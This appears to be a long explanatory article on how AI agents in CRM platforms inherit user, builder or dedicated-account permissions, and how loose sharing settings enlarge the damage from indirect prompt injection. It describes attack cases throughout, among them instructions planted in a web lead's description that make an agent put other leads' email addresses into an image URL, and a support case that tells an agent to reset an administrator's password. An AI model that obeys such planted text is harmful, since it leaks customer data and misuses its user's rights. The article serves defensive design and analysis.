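# AI agents that inherit user permissions in CRM platforms, and how loose data sharing increases the damage from prompt injection

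## How a CRM decides who sees which data, and what prompt injection is

Companies use customer relationship management (CRM) platforms to store and manage records of customers, sales leads, deals and support cases. The vendors of two widely used platforms, Salesforce and Microsoft Dynamics 365, now offer AI agents on them. These agents are programs built around a large language model that look up records, change them and send messages when an employee asks in ordinary language. An agent needs access rights to do this, and it often uses those of the employee who calls it. Anyone who takes control of the agent then has those rights too, so the harm depends heavily on how much of the company's data that employee could already open.

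Suppose a salesperson asks the agent to summarise a new lead, the record of a possible customer who filled in the contact form on the company's website. In the description box, that person has typed instructions for the agent to collect the email addresses of other leads and add them to the web address of an image in its answer. The agent reads the instructions along with the rest of the record and follows them. When the image loads on the salesperson's screen, the email addresses are sent to their server. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described this attack after security researchers demonstrated it on Salesforce, which has since closed that particular route.

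The salesperson was allowed to read the other leads, so the requests passed the platform's permission check without anyone stealing a password.

### The checks on a read request

Salesforce sorts its data into objects, records and fields. Salesforce's *Tips and Hints for Sharing Data* compares an object, such as Contact or Case, to a spreadsheet in which each record is a row and each field is a column. Salesforce runs three checks before allowing a request to read a single cell.

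The platform first checks the user's rights to the object, meaning the type of record. Every user has one profile, which lists the types of record the user may read, create, edit or delete. Administrators can grant further rights through permission sets. A user without the Read right on cases cannot open any case, even one that a colleague has shared.

Field-level security then controls which fields of a record a user can read or edit. Salesforce describes an object with twenty fields, five of which an administrator hides from certain users. A recruiting team might let all staff see every open position but hide the minimum and maximum bonus.

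The check on the individual record is the intricate one. It begins with ownership: each record belongs to a user or to a queue (a shared list from which a team picks up work), and an owner with the Read right on the object can read it. For everyone else the starting point is the organization-wide default, the baseline access that users have to records owned by others. The company chooses it separately for each object, so customer accounts may be open while deals stay closed. Salesforce's *Control Access to Records*, a training unit for administrators, has definitions of the main settings:

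- Private: only the owner, and people above the owner in the role hierarchy, can see or edit the record.
- Public Read Only: all users can see it, but only the owner and the people above can edit it.
- Public Read/Write: all users can see and edit it.

When a record is private by default, other mechanisms can give users access to it. The role hierarchy gives managers the access that the people below them have. Sharing rules give a group of users access to records selected by their owner or by the value of a field. For example, a rule might show two chemical engineers all accounts in the chemicals industry. Owners can also share a record manually or add colleagues to its team. A user who can see a deal can automatically see the customer account behind it, and administrators cannot turn this off.

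All of these mechanisms add access. Bertuzzi explains in *Salesforce Visibility Explained* that Salesforce keeps a table of grants for an object unless the object's default is Public Read/Write. Each row lists a record, a user or group, a level of access and the reason for the grant. If several rows apply to the same person, Salesforce uses the most permissive one. An administrator therefore cannot use a sharing rule to remove access that the default already grants.

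Salesforce does have a tool that reduces access, the restriction rule, which filters the records that the other mechanisms have opened. But according to *Considerations*, Salesforce's notes on these rules, they cover only contracts, quotes, tasks, events, a few other objects and those that customers define themselves. The list omits leads, accounts, contacts, opportunities (the platform's word for deals) and cases, which are the records a thief would most want.

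Some permissions bypass record sharing altogether. "View All" on an object lets a user read every record of that type, whoever owns it, and "Modify All" also lets them edit and delete those records. Salesforce renamed these permissions "View All Records" and "Modify All Records" in its Spring '25 release, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars. "View All Data" and "Modify All Data" grant the same access across all objects. Salesforce's *Comparing Security Models* recommends such overrides for people who maintain the data itself, for instance by removing duplicates or transferring records in bulk.

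Put together, a user can read a given field of a given record when this condition holds:

*object check* AND *field check* AND (*record sharing* OR *View All*)

The object and field checks can each stop a request on their own. The record-sharing check passes if any one of its routes passes: ownership, the default, the hierarchy, a sharing rule, or one of the smaller mechanisms. Each new rule or right that an administrator adds can therefore only make the record-sharing check easier to pass.

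Take a company with a Western and an Eastern sales division, an arrangement that Salesforce uses in its own documentation. The default for accounts is Private. The Western salespeople like to work together, so a sharing rule opens every account owned by a member of their team to the rest of that team. The Eastern division has no such rule. A Western salesperson with the Read right on accounts now tries to open three of them, and the outcome changes with the settings:

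| Account | Private default with the Western rule | Public Read Only default | Private default, but she has View All Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | Readable, as owner | Readable | Readable |
| A Western colleague's | Readable, through the sharing rule | Readable | Readable |
| An Eastern salesperson's | Closed | Readable | Readable |

If field-level security hides the customer's credit limit from salespeople, she can't see that field on any of the three, whichever column applies. If the owner of the Eastern account adds her to the team for one deal with that customer, automatic sharing lets her read the account as well.

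Dynamics 365 has close equivalents, but objects are called tables and fields are called columns. A security role gives each user privileges on a table at a chosen access level, from the user's own records up to those of the whole organisation. Administrators restrict sensitive columns through security profiles, as described in Microsoft's *Column-level security to control access*.

### Why companies leave records open

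Salesforce advises administrators to set each object's default access for its most restricted user, then open access selectively. Many companies don't follow this advice, for sensible reasons.

The simplest reason for open access is that a CRM exists to share information about customers. West Monroe, a consultancy that sets up Salesforce for clients, usually favours leaving accounts and contacts open, particularly where several salespeople deal with the same customer. A salesperson about to offer a second product should know what colleagues have already proposed and whether the customer is happy. The consultancy also argues that staff who are denied access too often stop entering data and keep private lists, which leaves the company with less information and no control over it. This is a practitioner's opinion without figures to support it, but the mechanism is plausible.

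The common requirements that Salesforce lists for its architects include a "buddy" who can look after accounts when the usual person is ill or on holiday, and a credit department that needs all the accounts of a business unit. The list also includes operations staff who need a whole country's sales data, and managers whose reports have to add up the work of everyone below them. Salesforce meets most of these requirements with a targeted rule or a team, but an open default meets them all at once and needs no upkeep.

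Keeping record access up to date takes a lot of computation in a large company. When an administrator moves one employee to another branch of the hierarchy, the platform has to recalculate who may see that employee's records. Salesforce's *Designing Record Access for Enterprise Scale* (2025) describes an extreme case in which 300,000 contacts are filed under a single account. If a user loses access to one of those contacts, the platform has to scan the other 299,999 before it can decide whether the user should still see the account. Objects with a Public Read/Write default need no table of grants. Salesforce Ben's *Data Skew in Salesforce*, a guide on an independent site for Salesforce professionals, suggests, among other things, that companies with such lopsided data consider that default. The purpose is to improve speed, but the change also makes the data less confidential.

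Access to fields works the same way. Large companies can have hundreds of fields, and keeping permission sets up to date is tedious. Salesforce now offers a "View All Fields" right, which lets users see every field of an object, including any added later. *Discover What's New with Access Control for Winter '26* presents it as a way to reduce administrative work and avoid missed access. If a company later adds a field for bank details, everyone with that right can see it from the first day.

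Complaints also push companies toward broader access. An employee who cannot open a record reports it within minutes, but Salesforce tells its architects that they typically will not hear about users who can see something they shouldn't. Bertuzzi describes the result as a classic bad habit, in which a company sets strict defaults, somebody hits an "Insufficient Privileges" error, and an administrator grants Modify All to make the problem go away. AutoRABIT asserts that most companies start with broad permissions and generous sharing rules. Because it sells security software for Salesforce, its word is weak evidence for "most", though the incentives all favor broad access.

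These choices assume that the threat is an employee. West Monroe considers the risk of a disgruntled employee leaving with a customer list, but concludes that poor adoption of the system is the bigger problem and that a determined employee would get the list anyway. Salesforce finds it acceptable for a sharing rule to give a sales manager more access than necessary because the manager is "a trusted individual". Both judgements are reasonable when the risk depends on the intentions of someone the company has hired and can dismiss. But an agent that takes instructions from a web form can use a trusted person's rights in ways she never intended. Bertuzzi, who leans towards restriction when in doubt, still calls Public Read Only usually a safe default for collaboration inside the company. When agents have the same access as users, the safety of that setting depends on who can submit text that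 the agents will read.

### Instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system will later read, so that it follows them. Willison coined the broader term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a carelessly written program runs them. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the person using a model tricks it into giving a forbidden or embarrassing answer. The distinction matters for a CRM because the person using the agent is the victim and may never see the text that redirected it.

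Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text purely as a value. A language model has no such separation. When the salesperson asks for her summary, the software combines the developer's instructions, her question and the contents of the lead into one long text. It splits this text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the model computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. In a December 2025 post quoted by ITPro, an official of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". If the likely continuation is a request to search all leads, the surrounding software runs the search.

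Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed by scanning incoming text for suspicious phrases, putting markers around the parts that are data, and training models to give priority to real instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. The markers are themselves tokens, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. The official claimed that prompt injection may never be *totally* mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, which leaves room for measures that make attacks rarer. Infosecurity Magazine overstated this argument when it reported that such measures are "doomed to failure".

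Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, and elsewhere he calls even 99% a failing grade in security. He reasons that an attacker can keep looking for the gap. For example, if one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one wording will also stop near copies, but an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording. Submitting a contact form also takes almost no effort.

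The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program tricked into misusing its access rights by someone who lacks those rights. The term fits the CRM closely, because the stranger who wrote the lead would fail every check in the read condition, while the agent passes them by acting for the salesperson. The condition depends on the user, the record and the field, but not on who wrote the instruction that prompted the request.

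### Ways in and ways out

A company that sells things has to let strangers write to it, and much of what they write goes straight into the CRM. Web forms create leads, and emails to a support address become cases, often with the sender's text copied in full. Partner and customer portals let outsiders log in, and some let them create or edit records. Salesforce's public-sector product has ready-made bundles of rights for users including job applicants, people seeking grants, and members of the public who file complaints or submit evidence, any of whom may have a text box to fill in. The Record, a security news site, reports an NCSC example in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it for interview.

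Companies do restrict these entry points, but mostly to stop outsiders from reading data. Salesforce has separate defaults for internal and external users, and it fixes the default at Private on every object for visitors who have not logged in. In one of its training exercises, an administrator at a fictional company opens all deals to employees but not to partners. Salesforce presents this as good practice, and it does stop partners from snooping. It does much less against injection, because the attacker only needs to write one record and wait for an employee's agent to read it. The agent has the employee's permissions, so the injected instructions can then reach every deal.

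Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content such as the planted text, and it can communicate with the outside. The third condition provides an exit channel, which is any route by which data can leave the platform and reach an attacker. An agent that can send email has one. So does an agent whose answers can include a link or an image, because the web address can contain the stolen text, which reaches the attacker's server when someone clicks the link or the image loads.

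A CRM agent meets two of the conditions almost by definition, because customer records are private data and many contain text that customers wrote. The third condition, a way to send data out, is optional, and Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking it. His conditions cover data theft, but an injected instruction can do other damage. An agent with permission to edit or delete records can corrupt a sales pipeline without sending any data out.

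Security specialists use the term blast radius for all the data and actions an attacker can reach through a hijacked agent. The NCSC's advice, as Security Boulevard summarises it, is to assume that some injections will succeed and to use controls outside the model to keep the blast radius small. The data within it is at most every field of every record that meets the read condition for the user whose rights the agent is using. The agent's tools may narrow that, for example if it can search leads but not cases. *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, Salesforce's guide to connecting outside agents to its platform, describes a typical case in which an agent only has to identify a customer and read the case history. It receives a service representative's permission set, and with it access to deals in progress, billing data, financial records and internal notes. In the two-division company, the Eastern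 account is outside the blast radius of an agent working for the Western salesperson as long as the default is Private. Once an administrator changes the default to Public Read Only, perhaps to help with holiday cover, the blast radius includes every account the company has.

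## Whose rights an agent uses, according to the platforms' documentation

A CRM checks a user's rights to decide whether to release a field. When an agent makes the request, that user could be the employee who asked the question (the invoking user), an account the company created for the agent, or the person who built the agent. The running user is the one whose rights the platform checks. Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which sells software for IT and customer service departments, together document four ways of choosing the running user.

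Text planted by an attacker can make an agent misuse anything it can read or change while working for a user, so the agent's access limits the possible damage. If the agent can read or change things the user can't, the user can also use that extra access just by asking the agent, without any prompt injection.

| Design | What the agent can reach (A) | Who can gain access they should not have |
|---|---|---|
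| Pass-through inheritance | U | Anyone who plants text the agent reads |
| Dedicated agent user | The rights of the agent's own account | The same attacker, and any caller with fewer rights than that account |
| Builder's credentials | The rights of the person who built the agent | The same attacker, and any caller with fewer rights than the builder |
| Intersection of rights | The overlap of U and the agent's own rights | The same attacker, within a smaller area |

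Under pass-through inheritance and intersection, an agent can't access anything that the user calling it can't. A dedicated account and intersection both let an administrator give the agent less access than the user has. Only intersection provides both limits, and several of the products that offer it are still previews.

### The employee's own rights

Salesforce sells its agents under the name Agentforce and calls those that help staff employee agents. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* describes an employee agent as logged in as the person it is helping. A manager and a junior colleague can use the same agent, and each sees only the data their role permits. In the company with two sales divisions, a Western salesperson's agent can open the same accounts she can, which include her Western colleagues' accounts but not the Eastern ones.

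There is a good case for this design. Pass-through inheritance applies the company's existing rules about who may see what, unchanged, so nobody has to write and maintain a second set for agents. Salesforce's *Employee Agents*, written for administrators, says the agents automatically respect all existing sharing settings, "letting admins breathe easy". Switching on an agent gives employees no access they didn't already have. Each action also happens under a named person's login, so an investigator can trace it to that person.

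These arguments address an employee who tries to use the agent to see another team's deals, but not a stranger whose text redirects the agent. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, used to recommend tying a personal agent's credentials to its user. It included a caveat that it repeats in *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026): "if the user can issue refunds, so can the agent."

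Running an agent under the user's identity also weakens the audit trail. Glean, a workplace search company whose agents use the invoking user's identity by default, notes that the logs then record the agents' actions as the user's own. After an injection, such a log would show that the salesperson looked up four hundred leads, and she would have to explain the lookups.

Salesforce uses pass-through inheritance for outside agents too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application call tools on other systems, and a company might use it to connect Anthropic's Claude to its CRM. An employee signs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. The application then receives a token tied to her account and sends it with every call. Salesforce runs each call as her, with the same object, field and sharing checks as in the browser. A second token lets the application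 stay connected without asking her to sign in again. If an administrator revokes this second token, the agent can no longer act for her.

Salesforce rules out a shared service account for these connections, because every call would then run as one identity, and the individual limits and the audit trail would be lost. Its event log records the name of the connecting application, the user, the object, the operation and the time. An investigator can therefore tell the agent's actions from those the salesperson took by hand, which answers much of the objection about logs.

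Salesforce also tells architects to build the agent's permission set from scratch, starting from a list of what the agent has to do. This is hard to reconcile with the sign-in rule, under which the agent runs with the employee's own permissions. If an administrator removes the agent's access to billing data, the employee loses access too. The company could give her a second account for agent work, or use Salesforce's Agent Fabric, which can limit individual tool calls. Otherwise, she signs in with her everyday account and the agent gets everything in U.

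### An account for the agent

A customer who asks a company's website chatbot about an order usually has no employee login, so the agent has no employee's rights to inherit. Salesforce's service agents, which companies use on such public channels, instead run under a dedicated agent user. Salesforce's command reference *org create agent-user* describes this user as an account with its own profile and permission sets but no password, so nobody can log in with it. The account can access only the data that an administrator grants it.

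This lets the administrator keep A small, but any customer may write in, so an agent that answers questions about orders needs access to every customer's orders. The platform's permission check cannot distinguish between customers, because the agent runs as the same user for all of them. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* gives the example of an agent that identifies people by email address, where someone could type another person's address and see restricted information. The company has to design the agent's actions to keep customers' data separate. For instance, it can store the verified identity in a variable that the customer cannot change, and hide refund requests until verification is complete.

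Loose sharing settings affect these accounts too. Salesforce warns that the role hierarchy and organization-wide defaults can unintentionally expand an agent's access. If account records are Public Read Only, an administrator who gives the agent the Read right on them lets it read all of them.

Employees can also gain access to extra data through an agent's dedicated account. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) describes an agent that summarises deals under a service account with access to every opportunity. A sales representative who asks it about deals at risk gets data that she could not have pulled from a standard report. Obsidian, which sells tools for finding such agents, writes as if all Agentforce agents worked this way, which contradicts Salesforce's documentation on employee agents. The risk still exists wherever staff can call an agent that has its own account.

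The identity an agent runs under depends mainly on the agent's type. Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks*, a reference for developers, lists two types, service (the default) and employee, and requires a default agent user for service agents. A copy of Salesforce's developer library on skills.sh tells developers to remove that setting from employee agents. The channel matters indirectly, because a public website has no logged-in employee for the agent to run as. Salesforce's November 2025 implementation guide says an agent runs in the logged-in user's context when employees use it "in Salesforce", and the company's training material says the same of employee agents in Slack and on mobile devices.

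An exception applies to software that reaches an agent through Salesforce's programming interface. Salesforce's *Agent API Examples* documents a setting named "bypassUser". If a developer sets it to true, the session runs as the user assigned to the agent; if false, it runs as the user whose token the software presented. Salesforce's sample request sets it to true, so a developer who copies the sample will run sessions as the agent's assigned user, perhaps without noticing.

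### The builder's credentials

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, which can connect to CRM platforms and many other systems. When the person building an agent (the "maker") adds a tool that needs a login, he can let the agent use his own. Everyone who talks to the agent then uses that tool with the maker's access. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

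Suppose a sales operations manager who can read every account builds an agent to answer questions about customers, and publishes it to the company's chat. If the agent uses the manager's permissions, a Western salesperson can read Eastern accounts by asking it, even though the default for accounts is Private. Planted text can also cause the agent to retrieve those accounts, no matter who is using it when it reads the text. The administrator's careful limits on the salesperson's own permissions prevent neither.

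Builders have ordinary reasons for supplying their own credentials. Duffy (2026), asking for help on a Microsoft forum, wanted colleagues to get answers that included ServiceNow data and thought it was enough that he had read-only access himself. He found the option for maker-provided credentials and reported that it worked. Microsoft recommends using the builder's credentials only for low-risk purposes, such as getting a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a given postal code, and the user's own where access must be restricted. But some channels, including mobile apps, don't support user authentication for tools, so builders there have a strong reason to use their own login.

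Sources disagree about whether agents use the creator's or the user's credentials by default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's. Microsoft's documentation says only that administrators start with both options enabled and that the creator can choose between them. Duffy had to look for the setting in January 2026, which suggests that his tool started with the users' credentials. The default may differ between tools or may have changed. Maxwell-Stewart gives no figures to support his view that agents typically run with the creator's access.

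Administrators can now block any use of the builder's credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, an IT company, the block was scheduled for general availability on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. When it is on, each tool call needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail.

### Overlapping the two sets of rights

Microsoft sets out the logic of intersection most plainly for Dynamics 365 Business Central, which is business management software and not a CRM. Agents there have their own permission sets, as users do. When someone schedules a task, the agent may do only what both of them may do. Microsoft's preview documentation works through five permissions:

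| What the agent tries to do | Who has the right | Result in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Both | Allowed |
| Change a customer's details | Both | Allowed |
| Delete a customer | Only the user | Blocked |
| Post a sales order | Only the user | Blocked |
| Look up an item | Only the agent | Blocked |

The restrictions in the third and fourth rows limit prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an order cannot make this agent delete customers, even though the user it works for can delete them. The restriction in the last row stops the user from reading items through the agent.

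If the agent stops to ask for human help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, even if someone else scheduled it. For example, suppose a clerk schedules the task and a warehouse manager who can read items answers the request. The agent can now look up items, because both it and the manager have that right, but it still cannot delete customers, no matter who answers.

Using the rights of the person who has just made a decision makes sense, but an attacker's text might cause the agent to ask for help and a more senior employee might answer. The task would then continue with only the rights that the employee and the agent share, which could be broader than before. Microsoft describes no such attack. The agent's own permission set would still limit the damage, so it should be narrow enough to be safe even if the person who replies has the broadest rights of anyone likely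 to do so.

ServiceNow takes the overlap several times over. A request there can pass through a workflow, an agent and a tool, and each can have two controls. An access control list decides who may start it. A role mask then decides which of the caller's roles it may use. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives the order in six steps. Take a support supervisor with four invented roles (read cases, edit cases, read billing and administer users), who asks for a summary of a complaint:

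| Step | What the platform checks or removes | Roles left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Workflow access list | Requires "read cases", which she has | All four |
| 2. Workflow mask | Does not permit "administer users" | Read cases, edit cases, read billing |
| 3. Agent access list | Requires "edit cases", which is among the three left | The same three |
| 4. Agent mask | Does not permit "read billing" | Read cases, edit cases |
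| 5. Tool access list | Requires "read cases" | The same two |
| 6. Tool mask, for tools of the kind called skills | Permits only "read cases" | Read cases |

Each check after the first uses only the roles left by the previous masks. If the agent's access list at step 3 had required "administer users", the request would have failed, even though the supervisor has that role. For the same reason, an instruction hidden in the complaint cannot use her "administer users" role to reset a password, but it can still cause the agent to request any other case she can open with "read cases".

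These steps assume that the agent runs as a "dynamic user", ServiceNow's term for whoever or whatever invoked it. This is the default, and without a mask it amounts to pass-through inheritance. An administrator can instead choose an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. At step 4 the platform would then apply all of that account's roles without masking, so this one setting can undo role restrictions applied earlier in the chain. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* presents the AI user as a way to complete tasks that need elevated privileges, and states that they will succeed even when the caller has lower privileges. The agent's tools run as dynamic users, so they take on the AI user's identity from the agent that invokes them.

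Intersection can also leave an attacker the rights he needs. WorkOS gives the example of a vice president of sales who may read the CRM, write to it, send email and change billing. Her prospecting agent has a ceiling of reading the CRM and sending email, so it gets only those two permissions. When a support representative who may only read the CRM starts the same agent, it can only read the CRM. The vice president's agent can no longer corrupt records or change billing, but reading customer records and sending email together still meet Willison's three conditions for data theft. WorkOS also concedes that the ceiling lets the agent read the CRM without specifying which accounts.

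Microsoft is moving in the same direction across its products. In July 2026, it recommended giving agents a dedicated identity with a named owner and roles based on the task (Microsoft, 2026). In October, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Dynamic Permissions for Entra, the company's service for managing logins and access. In the intended design, an agent starts with little or no authority and receives permissions for an approved task only while that task lasts, and a policy can stop it from exceeding its user's rights. For example, an agent that checks an expense claim could read the claim but not approve payment.

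The available product does not yet match that description. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026), a technical architect who specialises in Entra, describes trying the preview in November. He found that it did not support many types of resource and that some applications returned "Unable to check". He expects almost nobody to adopt it in this form.

### Actions that skip the checks

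Even when the running user is the right one, an agent can get data that this user is not allowed to see. Agents work through actions, which a company can build from Apex code (Salesforce's programming language) or from a Flow (an automation that administrators assemble on screen). Either can run in system mode, which skips some or all of the checks on the user's rights.

Developers need this for some jobs. A tool that looks for duplicate customers has to search accounts that the salesperson cannot open, or she will create a second record for a customer the Eastern division already has. If the tool returns only "this customer already exists", it reveals little. If it returns the full matching records, the salesperson's agent has Eastern accounts in the text it is working from, and a planted instruction can make the agent send them out. For such an action, A is U plus whatever the code returns,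 so the agent can have access to data that the user does not, even with pass-through inheritance.

A Flow that an agent calls normally runs in the user's context unless its builder switches it to system context. Apex, by contrast, traditionally ignored the user's object and field rights unless the developer asked for those checks, and applied record sharing only where the developer declared it. Older Apex therefore deserves the closest review, particularly code written for a fixed button on a page and later offered to an agent as an action. Obsidian describes a related recurring mistake, in which a developer turns on system mode to get past an inconvenient sharing rule and never revisits the change.

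### Salesforce's claim about retrieval

Agents often search a company's documents and records for passages similar to the question, then add them to the model's input. Salesforce's *Is Context Engineering the Key to Autonomous AI Agents* explains that the platform adds the acting user's credentials to each search, so the search returns only what that user may read. Salesforce concludes that this "architecturally prevents any possibility of privilege escalation via data retrieval".

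For an employee agent, the claim is largely correct. When the Western salesperson asks for similar deals, the filter removes the Eastern ones before the results reach the model, so no wording of the request can make the model reveal them. This is much stronger protection than instructing the model not to disclose them. It depends on search being the agent's only access to those records, since an action that runs in system mode can also fetch them.

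The claim is weaker for a service agent, which acts under its own user account. A filter based on that account's rights lets through every record the account can read, including records of customers who aren't in the conversation. One customer may therefore receive another's data, although this is not technically privilege escalation because no Salesforce user has exceeded their rights.

The filter removes only records the user may not see, which is its main weakness against prompt injection. A salesperson preparing for one meeting needs one account, but she may be able to read forty thousand. If an attacker plants an instruction to search for all of them, the agent searches with her credentials, and the filter removes nothing because she is allowed to see every result. Salesforce describes a similar injection in the same article, in which an attacker files a support case with instructions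 in the description to find the administrator's user record and reset the password. One of Salesforce's later safeguards checks again whether the user has permission for the action the model proposes. This stops the attack if an ordinary support representative is reading the case, but not if the reader is an administrator with the right to reset passwords. The company then has to rely on the markers around untrusted text or on additional business rules.

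### What customers have configured

Vendors' documentation doesn't show how customers configure these products. Microsoft can state that both kinds of credentials are initially enabled, but not how many builders chose their own credentials. Salesforce can recommend a minimal permission set for an agent user, but a hurried administrator might copy a service representative's permission set instead.

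A company's own settings pages don't fully show what data an agent can reach. Obsidian points out that two agents can look identical on the configuration screen and reach very different data, because access depends on every permission set, sharing rule, group membership and place in the role hierarchy, and on the mode in which each action runs. Obsidian sells software that works this out, but the point follows from how Salesforce combines access grants.

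## Calculating the damage: how sharing and speed combine

The loss from a hijacked agent depends on how many records it can reach, how fast it reads them, how long it runs and how quickly the data can leave the platform.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", for a program tricked into misusing its access rights, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory and let it write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

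The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy traces the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler held both its own rights and those of whoever ran it, and had no way to specify which applied to a given file. Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let the compiler specify which rights to use. If it tried to open the billing file with the user's rights, the request failed.

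Pass-through inheritance applies much the same fix to an agent by limiting it to the user's own permissions. This closes the loophole Hardy described, but it doesn't protect against instructions planted in a lead, because the attacker wants contacts that the salesperson is allowed to read, and the agent can therefore read them too.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that uses access its user lacks, such as when an employee who can't access the HR database asks the agent for everyone's salary and gets it. That can't happen under pass-through inheritance. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle permissions, also treats confused deputies and indirect prompt injection as separate types of attack. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include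 any agent whose legitimate rights an attacker exploits through injected text.

The answer depends on who counts as the requester. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: the requester lacks a right, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right as a result. The planted lead meets all four if the requester is the stranger who wrote it, but fails the first if the requester is the salesperson. Treating the stranger as the requester fits better, because the agent carried out the stranger's request.

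Hardy's fix worked because the programmers knew in advance that the statistics file needed the compiler's own rights and the debugging output needed the user's. An agent has to infer from a large amount of text what its user wants. *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies this as the difference from the traditional problem, in which it was unclear whom the deputy was acting for. David C, the NCSC official who compared language models to confused deputies, calls them "inherently confusable" for a related reason and advises companies to limit the damage.

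### Rights for a role and rights for a task

The standard way to limit the damage is least privilege, giving a user or program only the rights the current task requires. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should apply those principles to agents.

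A salesperson's CRM permissions cover everything her role might require over a year, far more than any one task needs. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for assigning permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. The same paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can use to compute the permissions each task needs.

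*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats working out which permissions a task needs as an open research problem. In its example, a developer asks an agent to comment on one item in a project tracker. The agent needs to open that item and write in its comment box, and should have no other access. If the developer then asks for a summary, the permissions have to change, but the agent's working text may already contain an attacker's words. Clearing the working text is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Requests are also often too vague to determine the right permissions. For example, "Prepare me for Thursday" could require access to one account or twenty.

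Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, a check on every access. CRM platforms already check an agent's ordinary queries this way, but they judge each query separately, without counting how many records the user has already read. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that actions can each satisfy a company's policy and together amount to a breach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names the lack of limits on cumulative actions as one of the main unresolved gaps.

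### A formula for the loss

A simple formula gives the most that a hijacked agent can steal:

*records lost* = min(R, v × t, c × t)

Let R be the number of records the agent can reach, v the number it reads per hour, c the number the exit channel can carry per hour, and t the number of hours until someone stops the agent. The number of records lost is the smallest of R, vt and ct, because the agent cannot steal a record that it can't reach, hasn't read or can't send out.

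The formula assumes the injection succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected loss is p times the formula's result. The formula also assumes that rates are steady and that the agent never reads the same record twice, so a real loss would usually be smaller.

A hypothetical company has 400 salespeople and 200,000 contacts. Each salesperson can read 500 contacts under private sharing and all 200,000 under public read access. A person opens 120 records an hour. An agent makes 720 queries an hour, one every five seconds, and each query returns 200 records, so it reads 144,000 records an hour. The company stops the breach after one hour.

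With an unlimited exit channel, the person takes 120 records under either setting, since min(500, 120) = min(200,000, 120) = 120. The agent takes min(500, 144,000) = 500 under private sharing and min(200,000, 144,000) = 144,000 under public read access. The table adds an exit limit of 10,000 records an hour, then a cut in readable fields from 30 to 5.

| Reader and sharing setting | Records lost, unlimited exit | Records lost, limited exit | Field values lost, limited exit, 30 fields | Field values lost, limited exit, 5 fields |
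|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, private | 120 | 120 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Person, public read | 120 | 120 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Agent, private | 500 | 500 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Agent, public read | 144,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

Opening the contacts to everyone multiplies the amount of data the agent can take by 288, but doesn't increase the amount the person can take. The limit on the exit channel reduces the agent's increase to a factor of 20.

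The sharing setting also determines how much data a quick response can protect. Under private sharing, the agent needs three queries, about 15 seconds, to read all 500 contacts. If there is no limit on the data it can send out, no security team is likely to react in time, but a slower response loses no additional contacts. Under public read access, the company loses another 2,400 contacts every minute for about 83 minutes, until the agent has read them all. Stopping the agent after ten minutes instead of an hour prevents the loss of 120,000 contacts.

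Reducing the number of visible fields has a less certain effect. The table measures the exit channel's capacity in records, but a real channel is limited by how many characters it can carry. If the fields are equally long, a channel that carries 10,000 records of 30 fields can carry 60,000 records of five fields, giving the thief as many field values as before, spread over six times as many people. The effect also depends on which fields are hidden. Hiding 25 fields of notes and deal history protects customers from embarrassment, but a fraudster may only want the name, email address and phone number that remain.

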